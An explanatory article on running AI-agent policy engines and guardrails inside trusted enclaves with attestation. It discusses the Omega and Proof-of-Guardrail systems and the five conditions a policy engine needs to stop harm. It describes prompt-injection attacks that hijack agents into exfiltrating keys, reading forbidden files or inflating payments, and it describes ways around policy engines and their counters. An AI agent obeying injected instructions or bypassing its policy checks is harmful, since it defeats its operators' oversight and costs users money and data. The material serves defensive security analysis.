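# Limits of hardware-enforced isolation: what a policy engine inside a trusted enclave cannot prevent

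## What an enclave and an attested policy engine guarantee

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a computer whose memory and code the processor shields from the operating system and from the people who run the machine. Companies use enclaves to process sensitive data on rented cloud hardware without having to trust the cloud provider's staff. A policy engine is a program that checks each action another program requests against a set of written rules (the policy) and permits or refuses the action. A policy for an AI agent, a language model that calls software tools on someone's behalf, typically lists which tools the agent may call, whom it may write to, how much it may spend and how many calls it may make.

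Researchers have recently begun to put policy engines for AI agents inside enclaves. The enclave keeps the machine's operator from tampering with the engine, and attestation lets an outsider check which engine is running. But these protections don't guarantee that the agent can't do damage, because a processor executes a badly written rule as reliably as a good one, and much of what determines an action's effect happens outside the enclave.

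### What the processor protects, and from whom

A cloud server runs many virtual machines under a hypervisor, the host software that starts them, schedules them and allocates their memory. In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor can read and write everything its virtual machines hold, so a rogue employee or an intruder who controls it can copy keys out of memory or alter a program while it runs. Enclave designers assume that the hypervisor is hostile.

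Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, how AMD's version protects against such a hypervisor. The memory controller on the processor chip encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the hypervisor never holds, and the processor encrypts the machine's registers whenever control passes back to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides which physical memory each address maps to, so with encryption alone it could swap two encrypted pages, or put back an old copy of one, without being able to read either. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the hardware checks memory accesses against it. Swapping a page or putting back an old copy raises a fault that the protected machine can catch.

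This protects confidentiality and integrity even against someone with full control of the host software. It does not guarantee availability, since the hypervisor can stop the virtual machine at any moment. The customer still has to trust AMD (its chips, its firmware and its handling of keys), the software that runs inside the enclave, and whoever physically houses the server. Asad and colleagues point out that the company housing the server usually also operates the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust it with the physical machine while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

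SEV-SNP's threat model, the stated list of attackers and attacks it is meant to withstand, excludes invasive physical attacks and side channels (unintended signals, such as timing, that reveal protected data). Researchers have carried out practical attacks through physical access to memory, and others have broken enclave platforms with software alone. Descriptions of enclaves often blur these limits. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a guide to securing AI systems, repeats a digital-asset custodian's claim that hardware enclaves withstand physical tampering, which is wrong for SEV-SNP.

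The products that go by the name of TEE differ in how much they isolate and in whom the customer must trust:

- Intel SGX, which dates from 2015, isolates a single application or a part of one. The protected code can be small, but a developer usually has to adapt the program to fit.
- Intel TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, which then counts as a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing software runs in it with little change, and an entire operating system comes inside the protected boundary along with it.
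- AMD SEV-SNP also produces CVMs. According to Asad and colleagues it differs from TDX mostly in naming and in details of the firmware interface.
- AWS Nitro Enclaves rest on Amazon's own hypervisor, and Amazon's key signs the attestations. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built on Nitro and list this openly as an assumption: they trust AWS to measure the code correctly and to protect the keys. A Nitro enclave can shield a program from the AWS customer who rents the server. It cannot shield the program from AWS.
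- Nvidia's confidential GPUs (the H100 and later) extend the protection to the graphics processor's memory and encrypt the link between it and the main processor. As Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, note, the GPU must work alongside a processor that has its own TEE.

Performance overhead is a weaker objection to hardware-enforced isolation than it used to be. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested language-model inference on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX. They measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 per cent when the system was well configured, but 30 to 40 per cent when common software was left at its default settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only performance, taking the security guarantee as given.

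### Attestation, step by step

Isolation alone gives remote users no assurance, because they cannot tell an enclave from an ordinary server whose owner claims to run one. Attestation gives them evidence in the form of a signed statement, rooted in a manufacturer's or cloud provider's key, of which code an enclave started with. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties their standard names. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the appraisal to decide whether to proceed. The verifier and relying party are often the same person or program. SEV-SNP is again the example here because Asad and colleagues document it in the most detail.

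The procedure starts at launch, with the measurement. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial contents page by page, a small separate processor on the AMD chip computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. Each page's entry takes in the result so far:

$$d_i = \text{SHA-384}(d_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

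The final value is the measurement, $m$. Changing a single byte changes $m$, as does loading the same code at a different address or in a different order. In a typical launch, $m$ covers the firmware, the operating system kernel with its start-up files and settings, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover disks mounted after booting, code downloaded later, or changes in memory as the system runs. If a policy engine fetches its rules from a file after launch, the verifier therefore cannot tell from $m$ whether they are the agreed rules.

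The running virtual machine then requests a report from the same small processor and may supply 64 bytes of its choice to include. The report also contains $m$, the firmware versions, and settings such as whether debugging is on. The processor signs the report with its attestation key, which it derives from the firmware version and from secrets that AMD fuses into the chip at manufacture. A chain of certificates connects that key to AMD's root certificate. Attackers go after the attestation key because anyone who has it can sign a report for any code, including code that never ran.

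The verifier's work begins before the report exists. It generates a random number $n$ (a nonce) and sends it over, and the virtual machine includes $n$ in its 64 bytes. When the report comes back, the verifier goes through these checks:

1. The certificate chain leads to AMD's root certificate, which the verifier should compare with a copy it already holds, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. AMD must not have revoked any certificate in the chain.
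2. The signature on the report is valid.
3. The value of $m$ equals the measurement the verifier expects.
4. The report contains the $n$ that the verifier has just sent.
5. The firmware is recent enough to be free of known holes, debugging is off, and the other settings match what the verifier requires.

To check $m$, somebody has to know in advance which measurement belongs to trustworthy software. For open-source code, that means building it from source and computing the hash. The build must be identical to the last byte, since a single embedded timestamp would change the hash. Somebody must also have read the source, because the measurement is "identity, not behavior," as Asad and colleagues put it, and an image with a back door still produces a valid report.

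A matching nonce $n$ proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose $n$. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it does not show when the values in the report were generated, and $m$ dates from launch. If an attacker took over the software through a bug an hour ago, the next report will still have a fresh signature and the correct $m$.

So far the report identifies a program. With the 64 free bytes it can also vouch for a particular piece of work. Jin and colleagues set this out for a public program $f$ that takes an input $x$ and a secret input $s$ and returns an output $r = f(x, s)$. Before requesting the report, $f$ computes

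$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

and places $d$ in the report. A user who has $x$ and $r$ recomputes the hash and compares. The argument then runs in three links. The signature shows that the platform issued the report and that nobody has changed it since. The measurement shows that $f$ was the program in the enclave. And because the source of $f$ is public, the user can see that $f$ only ever fills that field with the hash of its true input and true output, so $r$ must be what $f$ returned for $x$. The secret $s$ stays secret throughout. In their system $s$ is a developer's private AI agent and $f$ wraps it in a safety filter, so that users can confirm the filter ran without seeing how the agent works.

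For a policy engine, $x$ would be the requested action and $r$ the verdict. The same field can cover more data, because a hash has a fixed length regardless of the size of its input. An engine could report $\text{Hash}(n, p, x, r)$, where $p$ is the text of the policy, which would close the gap left by rules that arrive after launch. Asad and colleagues describe the general pattern in their SEV-SNP primer, which is to hash a longer document of claims, put the hash in the report, and send the document alongside.

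Even this fullest form of report is evidence only about a computation. It can establish that the engine, applying policy $p$, refused a payment. No signature from the enclave can show whether the payment then went through by another route, because that happens at the bank.

### Why put a policy engine in an enclave

The idea of one component that checks every access is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted to keep material of different classifications on shared computers, among users with different clearances, and commissioned a panel to find out how. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote up its findings. The panel's chief worry was a user acting as a hostile agent, who could modify the operating system so as to bypass or suspend its security controls, and it held that nobody could add protection against such a user to a finished system afterwards.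 Out of this work came the reference monitor, an abstract model of the component that enforces access rules. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked. No access happens without a check, a property also called complete mediation.
- It is tamper-proof. Nobody subject to the rules can alter the monitor or the data it relies on.
- It is small enough to verify. People can examine the whole of it and satisfy themselves that it works.

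A policy engine for an AI agent is a reference monitor in this sense. In 1972, Anderson's panel assumed that a machine's owner was trustworthy and that its users might be hostile. When an agent runs on rented hardware, or when a stranger offers it as an online service, the hostile party may instead be the machine's administrator, who can inspect, alter or stop an ordinary policy engine like any other process.

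Such an administrator can easily get around the policy engine in three ways. He can edit the rules, for example by raising a payment limit for ten minutes and then restoring it. He can skip the check by patching the engine in memory so that it approves every request, or by sending the agent's requests straight to the tools. He can also take the signing key. Many engines sign their approvals so that a payment system or database elsewhere can recognise them, and anyone who controls the host can read a key held in ordinary memory. This is the worst of the three, because someone with a copy of the key can approve whatever he likes from another computer, long after losing access to the first. Asad and colleagues list insiders with this kind of access in their paper on C8s, a system for running clusters of confidential machines: a cloud engineer with access to the hypervisor, a cluster administrator,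 and an intruder with full rights on one server. The usual defences are contracts and compliance certificates, which don't physically prevent any of these attacks.

A second motive concerns outsiders more than intruders. Jin and colleagues consider a developer who advertises a safety filter but does not run it, or runs a weakened version. Users of an online agent see only its answers, so they would never know. Here the developer is the administrator, and without attestation users have no reason to believe the claim.

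Moving the engine into an enclave protects well against edited rules and stolen keys. Rules that form part of the measured image cannot change without changing $m$, and a key that the engine generates inside the enclave need never leave it unencrypted. Because the enclave mainly protects the engine from tampering, it only partly prevents skipped checks. The administrator can no longer patch the engine, but he may still be able to route requests around it, and the processor will not stop him.

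Complete mediation depends on components outside the enclave and how people connect them. One way to achieve it is to give only the engine a credential that the action requires. C8s does something similar for data, releasing decryption keys only to software that has passed attestation. Another way is for the receiving end to require attestation. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of dangerous physical equipment, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, that accepts commands only from requesters whose attestation shows they comply with policy. Either way, every other path to the action has to be closed. The design also has to settle what happens when the operator switches the engine off, which no enclave prevents. Switching it off merely stops the agent if the tools wait for a verdict, but lets the agent act unchecked if they proceed by default.

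An enclave can even make it harder to meet the requirement that the trusted computing base (TCB) be small. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) it normally includes a full operating system kernel. The measurement identifies all that code exactly but doesn't make it easier to check. Some designs reduce this problem by dividing the virtual machine internally. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents one such design, Omega, an agent platform that runs the agents at a lower privilege level than the engine that supervises them.

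### Five conditions for preventing a harmful action

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers up to 10,000 dollars a day and runs the policy engine in an enclave. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a prompt injection, hidden text that makes the agent request a payment to the fraudster's account. The company can count on the engine to stop the payment only if all of the following are true.

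1. The platform isolates as promised. If the host can read the enclave's memory, alter its code or extract a key, the engine is back in the position of an ordinary process. Extraction of the attestation key is worse still, since forged reports would then pass every check above.
2. The report belongs to the machine the user is talking to. A genuine report from a well-run enclave proves nothing about a different computer that merely passes it along. The usual remedy is for the enclave to put a hash of its public key for the encrypted connection into the report, so that the user can match the report to the connection.
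3. Every consequential action passes through the engine. If the agent also has a saved login to the bank's website, the engine may never receive the request.
4. The facts the engine judges by are true and current. To apply a daily limit the engine needs to know the date and how much the agent has already spent. Birkholz and colleagues observe that for many TEEs the only clock is outside the enclave, where the enclave cannot trust it. The running total may sit on a disk the host controls, and while encryption stops the host from reading or rewriting the record, it does not stop the host from handing back yesterday's copy. Protection against that is called freshness, and it needs a separate mechanism. The supplier's account number, meanwhile, comes from a database that somebody else maintains.
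5. The rules refuse the harmful action. A policy that caps the amount and does not restrict the recipient will let the fraudster have 10,000 dollars a day.

If a condition fails, the theft may still not happen, because the administrator may be honest or the fraudster may not find the gap. But the company would then be relying on luck or on people's good behaviour, which it had set out to avoid. Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another, so even a flawless processor will not stop the payment if the policy allows it.

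Attestation helps with some of the five conditions more than others. It depends on the isolation and can't establish it, because a report is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. It can show that the user has reached the right machine, provided the enclave binds the report to the connection and the user checks. For mediation and the rules, it identifies the exact code and policy, which outsiders must then examine themselves. It also identifies the code that reads the facts, but not whether those facts are true. The eight cases that follow test these conditions, starting with the rules and the facts behind them and ending with attacks on the hardware.

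## Omega: an attested policy engine is only as good as its rules

Omega runs AI agents and the policy engine that supervises them inside one confidential virtual machine. AgenTEE is another agent design built on enclaves. Bodea and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Lisbon, published Omega in December 2025 and tested its rules against five kinds of attack. In the policy experiment, nobody tampered with the engine and the tool calls went through it as intended, so any harm still possible had to come from the rules.

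### How Omega checks an agent's actions

An agent offered as a cloud service depends on several companies: one supplies the language model, another the agent's code and prompts, others the tools, and the cloud provider runs the machine. Omega measures each component before use and adds the measurements to the agent's attested identity. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them inside it. Giving each agent its own virtual machine would be simpler, but Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds for each one, and a SEV-SNP server holds only about 500.

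The separation relies on SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which let the processor block less privileged code from accessing the memory of more privileged code. A small monitor runs at the highest level and sets the permissions of everything else. The policy engine runs one level down, as part of the software that starts and schedules the agents. The agents and the language models run at the lowest level. An agent has no network connection of its own, so it must ask the platform to send anything out.

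Agents act by sending messages in one of two standard formats, the Model Context Protocol for calling tools and Agent2Agent for contacting other agents. The engine extracts the relevant fields from each message and checks them against the policy. It forwards permitted calls and returns an error for forbidden ones. Omega puts no such restrictions on what an agent asks its language model, because a bad plan does no damage until the agent acts on it.

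The agent's developer writes a policy template, and the user fills in details such as the permitted recipients and sends the policy with the task. Omega's compiler translates it into the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The launch measurement doesn't include the user's policy, which arrives later, so Omega hashes the policy together with the task and the result and attests to them when the task ends. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a user who verifies this attestation can trust that a genuine Omega instance computed the result, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, and it doesn't show that the policy was a good one.

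Omega also logs every action and policy decision. The host controls the storage that holds the log, so Omega encrypts the entries and numbers them from a counter that only goes up. This exposes any attempt to alter an entry or restore an older copy. If the rules permitted a bad payment, the log will accurately record the payment and the decision to permit it.

A policy can test the following things, and can combine the tests with "and", "or" and "not":

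| Subject | What a rule can test |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Equal, greater or smaller, after adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or taking a remainder |
| Lists and text | Whether a list contains an item, whether one list or string lies within another, whether every element meets a condition, length, and match with a text pattern |
| Destination | Which server or agent the call goes to, and which capabilities it advertises |
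| The call itself | The function's name, and the name, type and value of its arguments |
| History | The number of calls to a function |
| The user | Whether the user gives permission to call the function |

Omega's rules have no test for the date, the sum of earlier payments or what the user originally asked. The limit of 10,000 dollars a day in the supplier example therefore has no direct equivalent in Omega. The nearest rule would allow five transfers of up to 2,000 dollars each, but the count would not reset at midnight.

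Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype that lacked the privilege levels and the measured start-up sequence. They used the time the processor takes to switch levels to estimate how much the missing isolation would slow a task. Their estimate, 0.005 to 0.03 per cent of the task's running time, may well be right. But the privilege levels are meant to stop a hijacked agent from overwriting the policy engine's memory, and the evaluation provides no evidence on whether they do.

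### What a zero per cent attack rate shows

For the policy experiment, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a set of security tests for agents that use tools. They gave an agent access to three servers with mock tools and put a malicious instruction into its context. They used 20 user prompts for each of the five attack types and repeated everything ten times with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An attack counted as a success if the agent called a forbidden tool or passed a harmful argument to a legitimate one.

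| Attack | User's request | Injected instruction | Rule against it | Success without policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Show my API keys | Email the keys to an outsider | Lists of permitted servers and email recipients | 99.5% |
| Multiple tool invocation | Buy a guitar | Always buy guitars in pairs | At most one purchase | 90% |
| Resource access violation | Read a log file | Read a forbidden file first | List of permitted files | 100% |
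| Privilege escalation | Read a log file | Show the user's credentials first | No rule allows the credentials tool, so the engine refuses it | 99.5% |
| Execution flow disruption | Transfer 125 dollars | Add 1,000 to the amount | Ask the user | 100% |

About 98 per cent of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one.

That zero is limited evidence, because the same people designed the attacks, built the mock tools and wrote a policy for each attack. Once a rule forbids a particular call, a working engine will always refuse it. The thousand trials used only five malicious instructions. They show that Omega's language can express a rule against each instruction and that the engine applied those rules every time, but not what share of attacks a policy would stop if its author had to write it in advance. Measuring that would require one team to write policies from a description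 of the agent's job and another team to attack them.

The enclave contributed nothing to the result either. All the attacks came through the agent's context, none from the host, and the same rules on an ordinary server would have refused the same calls. The zero should carry over to other language models, since the engine's verdict doesn't depend on which model produced the call, but the 98 per cent was measured on only one model with five instructions.

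Bodea and colleagues also measured utility, the share of prompts that led to the correct tool call. With GPT OSS 120B, it was 99 per cent normally, 71.2 per cent with the malicious instruction in the context, and 81 per cent when the policy was also on. They attribute the partial recovery to the error messages, which let the model try something else after a call fails. Utility was still 18 points below normal, as the policy blocks the harmful call but leaves the malicious text in the context. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 76 to 18.3 per cent and recovered only to 27.3 with the policy on. The researchers did not test the policy without the malicious instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rules interfere with ordinary work.

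### The 125-dollar transfer

A simple rule could catch each of the other four attacks, because each involved a recipient, file or tool that was not on a list, or a second purchase when the user wanted only one. The transfer attack is harder to catch. The user asks the agent to send 125 dollars to a seller, and the injected instruction makes it send 1,125 dollars instead. The function and recipient stay the same, and 1,125 dollars is an ordinary amount.

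Suppose the policy caps transfers at 2,000 dollars. The engine receives a message with a function, a recipient and an amount, and it permits 1,125 just as it would permit 125. In general, if the user wants to send $u$, the attacker adds $d$ and the cap is $c$, the inflated transfer passes whenever

$$u + d \le c$$

so an attacker who knows the cap can take up to $c - u$, here 1,875 dollars. A lower cap shrinks the loss but also blocks legitimate payments, and the loss only reaches zero when $c = u$. The rule would then have to contain the exact amount of this one payment.

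Omega's language can express that, since it accepts new values for each task, but the user has to supply them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) discuss two ways of producing rules for a single task and find both unattractive. If a language model writes the rule, the guarantee again depends on a language model. If users have to write it themselves, few will bother to do so in formal notation for every request. A payment form with a box for the amount would be workable, but a user who enters the recipient and the amount has done most of the agent's work.

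Bodea and colleagues fall back on asking the user for permission, and they mark the zero for this attack as depending on that permission. The protection this gives depends on what the user sees. Omega's permission test takes only the function's name as its argument, and a user who has just asked for a transfer will naturally agree to "transfer". The question has to show the amount, and the user has to read it. People who receive many such questions may stop reading them. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a 2026 AWS post about Amazon's own policy engine for agents, calls this "approval fatigue". An attacker may also falsify what the approver sees, as happened in the Bybit theft.

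### Rules enforced exactly as written

A policy engine enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Suppose someone misspells the name of the purchasing function in a rule that limits purchases to one. The engine then counts calls to a function that doesn't exist, so the count stays at zero and the limit never applies. As Bodea and colleagues describe it, Omega's compiler checks a policy's syntax, and a misspelt name in quotation marks is valid syntax. The enclave would protect the faulty rule from tampering, and the attestation would contain the rule's correct hash.

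A counting rule can fail even when every name in it is correct. Omega's rule against buying a second guitar permits a purchase if the number of calls is at most one. If the count excludes the pending call, it is zero for the first guitar and one for the second, so the engine permits both. The zero in the results suggests that the prototype counts the pending call, but whoever writes the policy needs to know that it does.

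A costlier mistake of this sort is possible in Dogwood, an extension of Amazon's policy language Cedar that adds counts and running totals. InfoQ (2026) reports Amazon's own example, in which a limit is mistakenly written to add up responses (transfers that have gone through) instead of requests. Suppose the limit is 5,000 dollars and three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive at the same time. None has settled yet, so the engine checks each against a running total of zero and allows all three, letting 6,000 dollars leave the account. Testing one transfer at a time would not reveal the mistake.

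Running totals also depend on where the counting starts. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for these rules, the history covers one session, and the customer's software generates the session's identifier and sends it with each request. A rule intended as a daily limit therefore applies per session. Opening a new session resets the total to zero, and a hijacked agent could do this too if it can choose the identifier.

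Rules can also be correct but incomplete. Bodea and colleagues give the example of an agent that can write files on the user's computer and tries to plant a back door in a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A rule against writing to that script would still let the agent write to every other file that the computer runs automatically. A rule that allows writes only to listed files also protects files its author never thought of. Omega refuses unlisted tools by default for the same reason. But this approach can't stop a permitted transfer of a harmful amount, or permitted calls that disclose private data or do harm in combination.

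### How many requirements can become exact rules

Some requirements have no exact rule at all. To find out how many, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first examined whether 80 published security and safety benchmarks for agents stated their requirements precisely enough for someone to check an agent's actions against them. In 61 per cent there were no stated requirements, only an expectation that the agent would show common sense. Another 24 per cent gave goals such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven of the 80 had verifiable requirements.

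They then took three policies apart, sentence by sentence or rule by rule, and judged which requirements ordinary program code could enforce:

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by exact rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (τ²-Bench) | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

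Most of the 93 need only a simple check, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket is the person who holds it. Five require more, such as tracking where a piece of information came from or enforcing the order of events.

Four kinds of requirement were hard to turn into enforceable rules. Some govern the agent's manner, such as requiring a neutral tone, and some forbid it to make things up. Others prescribe a procedure, such as asking for the traveller's details before the details of the trip. The last kind takes common sense to interpret, like the airline's instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a company can sometimes substitute a cruder rule, such as blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it will frustrate customers who complain in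 other words.

The 74 per cent figure is rough. It comes from benchmark policies, and companies' own policies may differ. Language models wrote the medical policy because the benchmark didn't have one; without it, the share rises to 59 of 69, or about 86 per cent. Hong and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, since someone may think of checks they missed. But even when code could enforce a requirement, someone has to be able to write the rule. Hong and colleagues left ten of the 34 medical rules unimplemented because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

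A percentage of requirements is also a poor measure of risk, because one requirement can matter more than all the others. In the supplier example, the company wants its agent to pay only genuine invoices. An engine can check an invoice against a list of suppliers and a record of deliveries, if the company keeps such records. Deciding whether an unusual invoice is genuine still takes judgement.

Exact rules can still prevent violations that prompting does not. When Hong and colleagues put the full policy in the prompt and trusted the model to follow it, between 20 and 78 per cent of tasks broke at least one enforceable requirement, depending on the model and on whether the simulated user was trying to cause a violation. With the rules in code the figure was zero, as they say, "by construction". Many of their tasks were ordinary work with no attack, so they could also measure whether the rules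 made the agents less useful, which was not measured in the Omega experiment. In these tests, the rules did not. GPT-5 completed 72 per cent of the in-car tasks with the rules on and 59 per cent with them off. On the airline tasks it completed 70 and 68 per cent, which is no real difference with 50 tasks.

### What formal analysis can and cannot prove about a policy

The best answer to faulty rules is a policy language that a computer can analyse. Cedar is the leading example for agents, because Amazon uses it in a commercial product. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced that product in March. It is a gateway between agents and their tools that checks each request against Cedar rules. Customers can write the rules themselves or have a language model draft them from plain English.

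Cedar's designers left out loops and anything that depends on stored state. With those gone, a program can translate a policy into a logical formula that describes its behaviour on every possible request. Write $A_P(q)$ for "policy $P$ allows request $q$", where $q$ includes the relevant facts about users and resources. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does:

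$$A_P(q) = \text{permit}_P(q) \land \neg\,\text{forbid}_P(q)$$

To find out whether a new version $P'$ permits anything that $P$ did not, the tool asks a solver (a program that searches for values that make a formula true) for a request that satisfies

$$A_{P'}(q) \land \neg A_P(q)$$

If the solver finds one, the author gets an example of a newly permitted request. If it proves that none exists, the new version is no more permissive than the old one for any request, including those nobody would have thought to test.

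Amazon's examples are mistakes that people really make. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing application into three for readability and adds a general ban on access to private photos. The analysis shows that the new version is stricter, although it looks equivalent, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. The post on agents describes an edit that accidentally loosens a policy. A shop forbids bulk discounts on limited editions, and an editor adds to the ban the condition that the order must exceed 200 items. The extra condition looks like a tightening, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the shop used to refuse.

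AWS says the product also checks that the tools and parameters named in a rule exist, which would catch the misspelt function name. It flags rules that allow everything or nothing, such as a discount for orders "of at least 100 or fewer than 100" items.

These results are unusually reliable. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes machine-checked proofs that five such analyses give neither false alarms nor false assurances, provided the solver is correct. Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. In three of them it found probable authoring mistakes, where rules duplicated one another or made one another pointless. If example policies from Cedar's own developers contain such mistakes, an ordinary company's policies surely do too.

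But each of these checks has to compare the policy with an earlier version or a stated property. The stricter photo policy counts as a mistake only because the developer wanted the two versions to match. If he had wanted to lock owners out, the same result would have shown that the change worked. A policy that caps transfers at 2,000 dollars passes every check even if the owner asked for 200 and the language model that drafted the rule added a zero. AWS writes that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". Mathematics can establish what a policy does, but a person has to state what they intended and may leave something out.

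The proofs also assume the facts in $q$ are correct. Dogwood computes a running total from past events and passes it to Cedar as an input, so a proof about the Cedar rule alone will not show that the total omits the transfers still in progress.

Once attestation has established which policy ran, an outsider could analyze that policy to confirm that an agent had no permission to send money to anyone off the supplier list. Omega doesn't offer this yet, because it compiles its rules for Open Policy Agent, and Cedar's analysis tools work only on Cedar policies.

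### What Omega leaves out of its threat model

Even perfect rules would not stop the attacks that Bodea and colleagues exclude from their threat model. They assume that the confidential-computing hardware works correctly, and they don't defend against physical attacks or side channels.

They also assume that a component continues to behave as it did when Omega validated it. Suppose a server that supplies market data passes attestation, and an attacker later exploits a bug in it. The server's measurement still matches, so Omega continues to forward permitted calls, with whatever data they contain, and to pass the server's replies back to the agent. The policy still limits the damage, since a malicious reply can't make the engine approve a forbidden call. But the agent may act on a false price by making calls that the rules allow.

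The policy engine has even less protection, because no other safeguard backs it up. The engine and the platform software, which includes Linux in the prototype, are both part of Omega's trusted computing base. A bug in either could let an agent bypass the rules entirely.

Denial of service is the remaining exclusion, and no enclave design could do much about it, since the hypervisor can always stop the virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues leave availability out of their formal proof because an attacker who controls the network can drop every message.

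### When stopping the engine stops the agent

The effect on safety depends on where the agent is running when the engine stops. In Omega, the agents share a virtual machine with the engine and can send things out only through it, so a host that halts the machine halts them too. If the host cuts the network instead, the agents' calls don't reach their destination. Either way, the company loses its agent for a while, but no unchecked payment goes out.

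An operator who has a copy of the agent's code could shut Omega down and start the same agent on an ordinary server. If the tools accept the agent's usual password from any computer, the agent can then use them without any rules. The company can prevent this the same way it prevents any other bypass of the engine, by keeping the credentials in the engine alone or by making the tools require attestation. If the engine runs separately from the agent, the company must also block calls during an outage, since otherwise anyone who can cause an outage could switch off the rules.

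A host can also do harm through timing. Omega writes its log in batches for speed, so if the host kills the machine just after a payment, the latest entries may never reach storage. A restart can also undermine rules that limit the number of purchases, because a count kept only in memory goes back to zero. The host can delay messages too. It can't read or change an encrypted order to sell shares, but it may be able to hold the order back until the price has moved, as long as the recipient still accepts it.

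Blocking the agent is safe only when doing nothing is safe. An agent that cancels fraudulent standing orders, or shuts down a pump when the pressure rises, prevents harm by acting. If the host stops the engine, the agent is blocked and the fraud continues or the pressure keeps rising, so the company needs a person or a second system that can step in without the engine.

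## Proof-of-Guardrail: an attested safety filter that makes mistakes

No exact rule can tell whether a reply is abusive or a piece of financial advice is misleading. For judgements like these, developers use a guardrail, often a language model trained to label messages safe or unsafe. A working policy engine never misapplies an exact rule, but a guardrail like this mislabels some messages even when it runs as designed. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California published Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that proves to users that a guardrail ran.

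### A public filter around a private agent

On their project page, Jin and colleagues illustrate false safety claims with a fictional finance bot. Its developer advertises "fact-checked responses" but has switched off the fact-checker. Hidden instructions tell the bot to promote the company's own stock, and users see only the enthusiastic recommendations.

With Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer puts a public wrapper program into an AWS Nitro enclave. The wrapper contains the guardrail's code and settings, and the enclave measures it at launch. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. In the experiments, the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs tools and answers messages on chat platforms, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. OpenClaw can reach GPT-5.1 only through a relay inside the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to every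 input, tool call and output. The prototype checks whole answers, so users can't see an answer appear word by word. The enclave then signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and the answer.

Jin and colleagues tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, labels content safe or unsafe. Loki, an open-source tool, picks out the factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web.

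### What a valid report tells the user

A user who verifies the report knows that this wrapper produced the answer with this guardrail switched on. This rules out both a disabled guardrail, like the finance bot's fact-checker, and a weakened copy.

The user still doesn't know what the private instructions are, and they could still include the finance bot's order to praise the company's stock. A fact-checker might stop an invented profit forecast, but an answer containing only true, favourable facts would pass and could be just as misleading. In the project page's example, the wrapper also adds a public instruction to give balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser. The report proves that the wrapper adds this instruction, but it can't prove that the model obeys it.

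The demonstration on Telegram proves less than the full design because its hash covers the answer but not the question. A genuine "Yes, that is safe" could be presented as the answer to a different question and still verify. The attestation report's timestamp would expose an old answer, but not one from a minute ago. The main design prevents this by hashing the question too.

The Telegram bot also writes a short summary of the attestation into the chat, including the line "tee_verified: true". Any chatbot could write that line without running in an enclave, so only the signed document is evidence. The user has to request that document with a separate command and then check it.

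### Tamper tests and running costs

To test the verification, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100 trials, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time, because the changed code gave a different measurement, the changed report had an invalid signature, and the changed answer no longer matched its hash. This shows that the prototype uses hashes and signatures correctly. None of the trials tried to get harmful content past an unmodified guardrail.

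The enclave made each step 25 to 38 per cent slower:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer (Llama Guard test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
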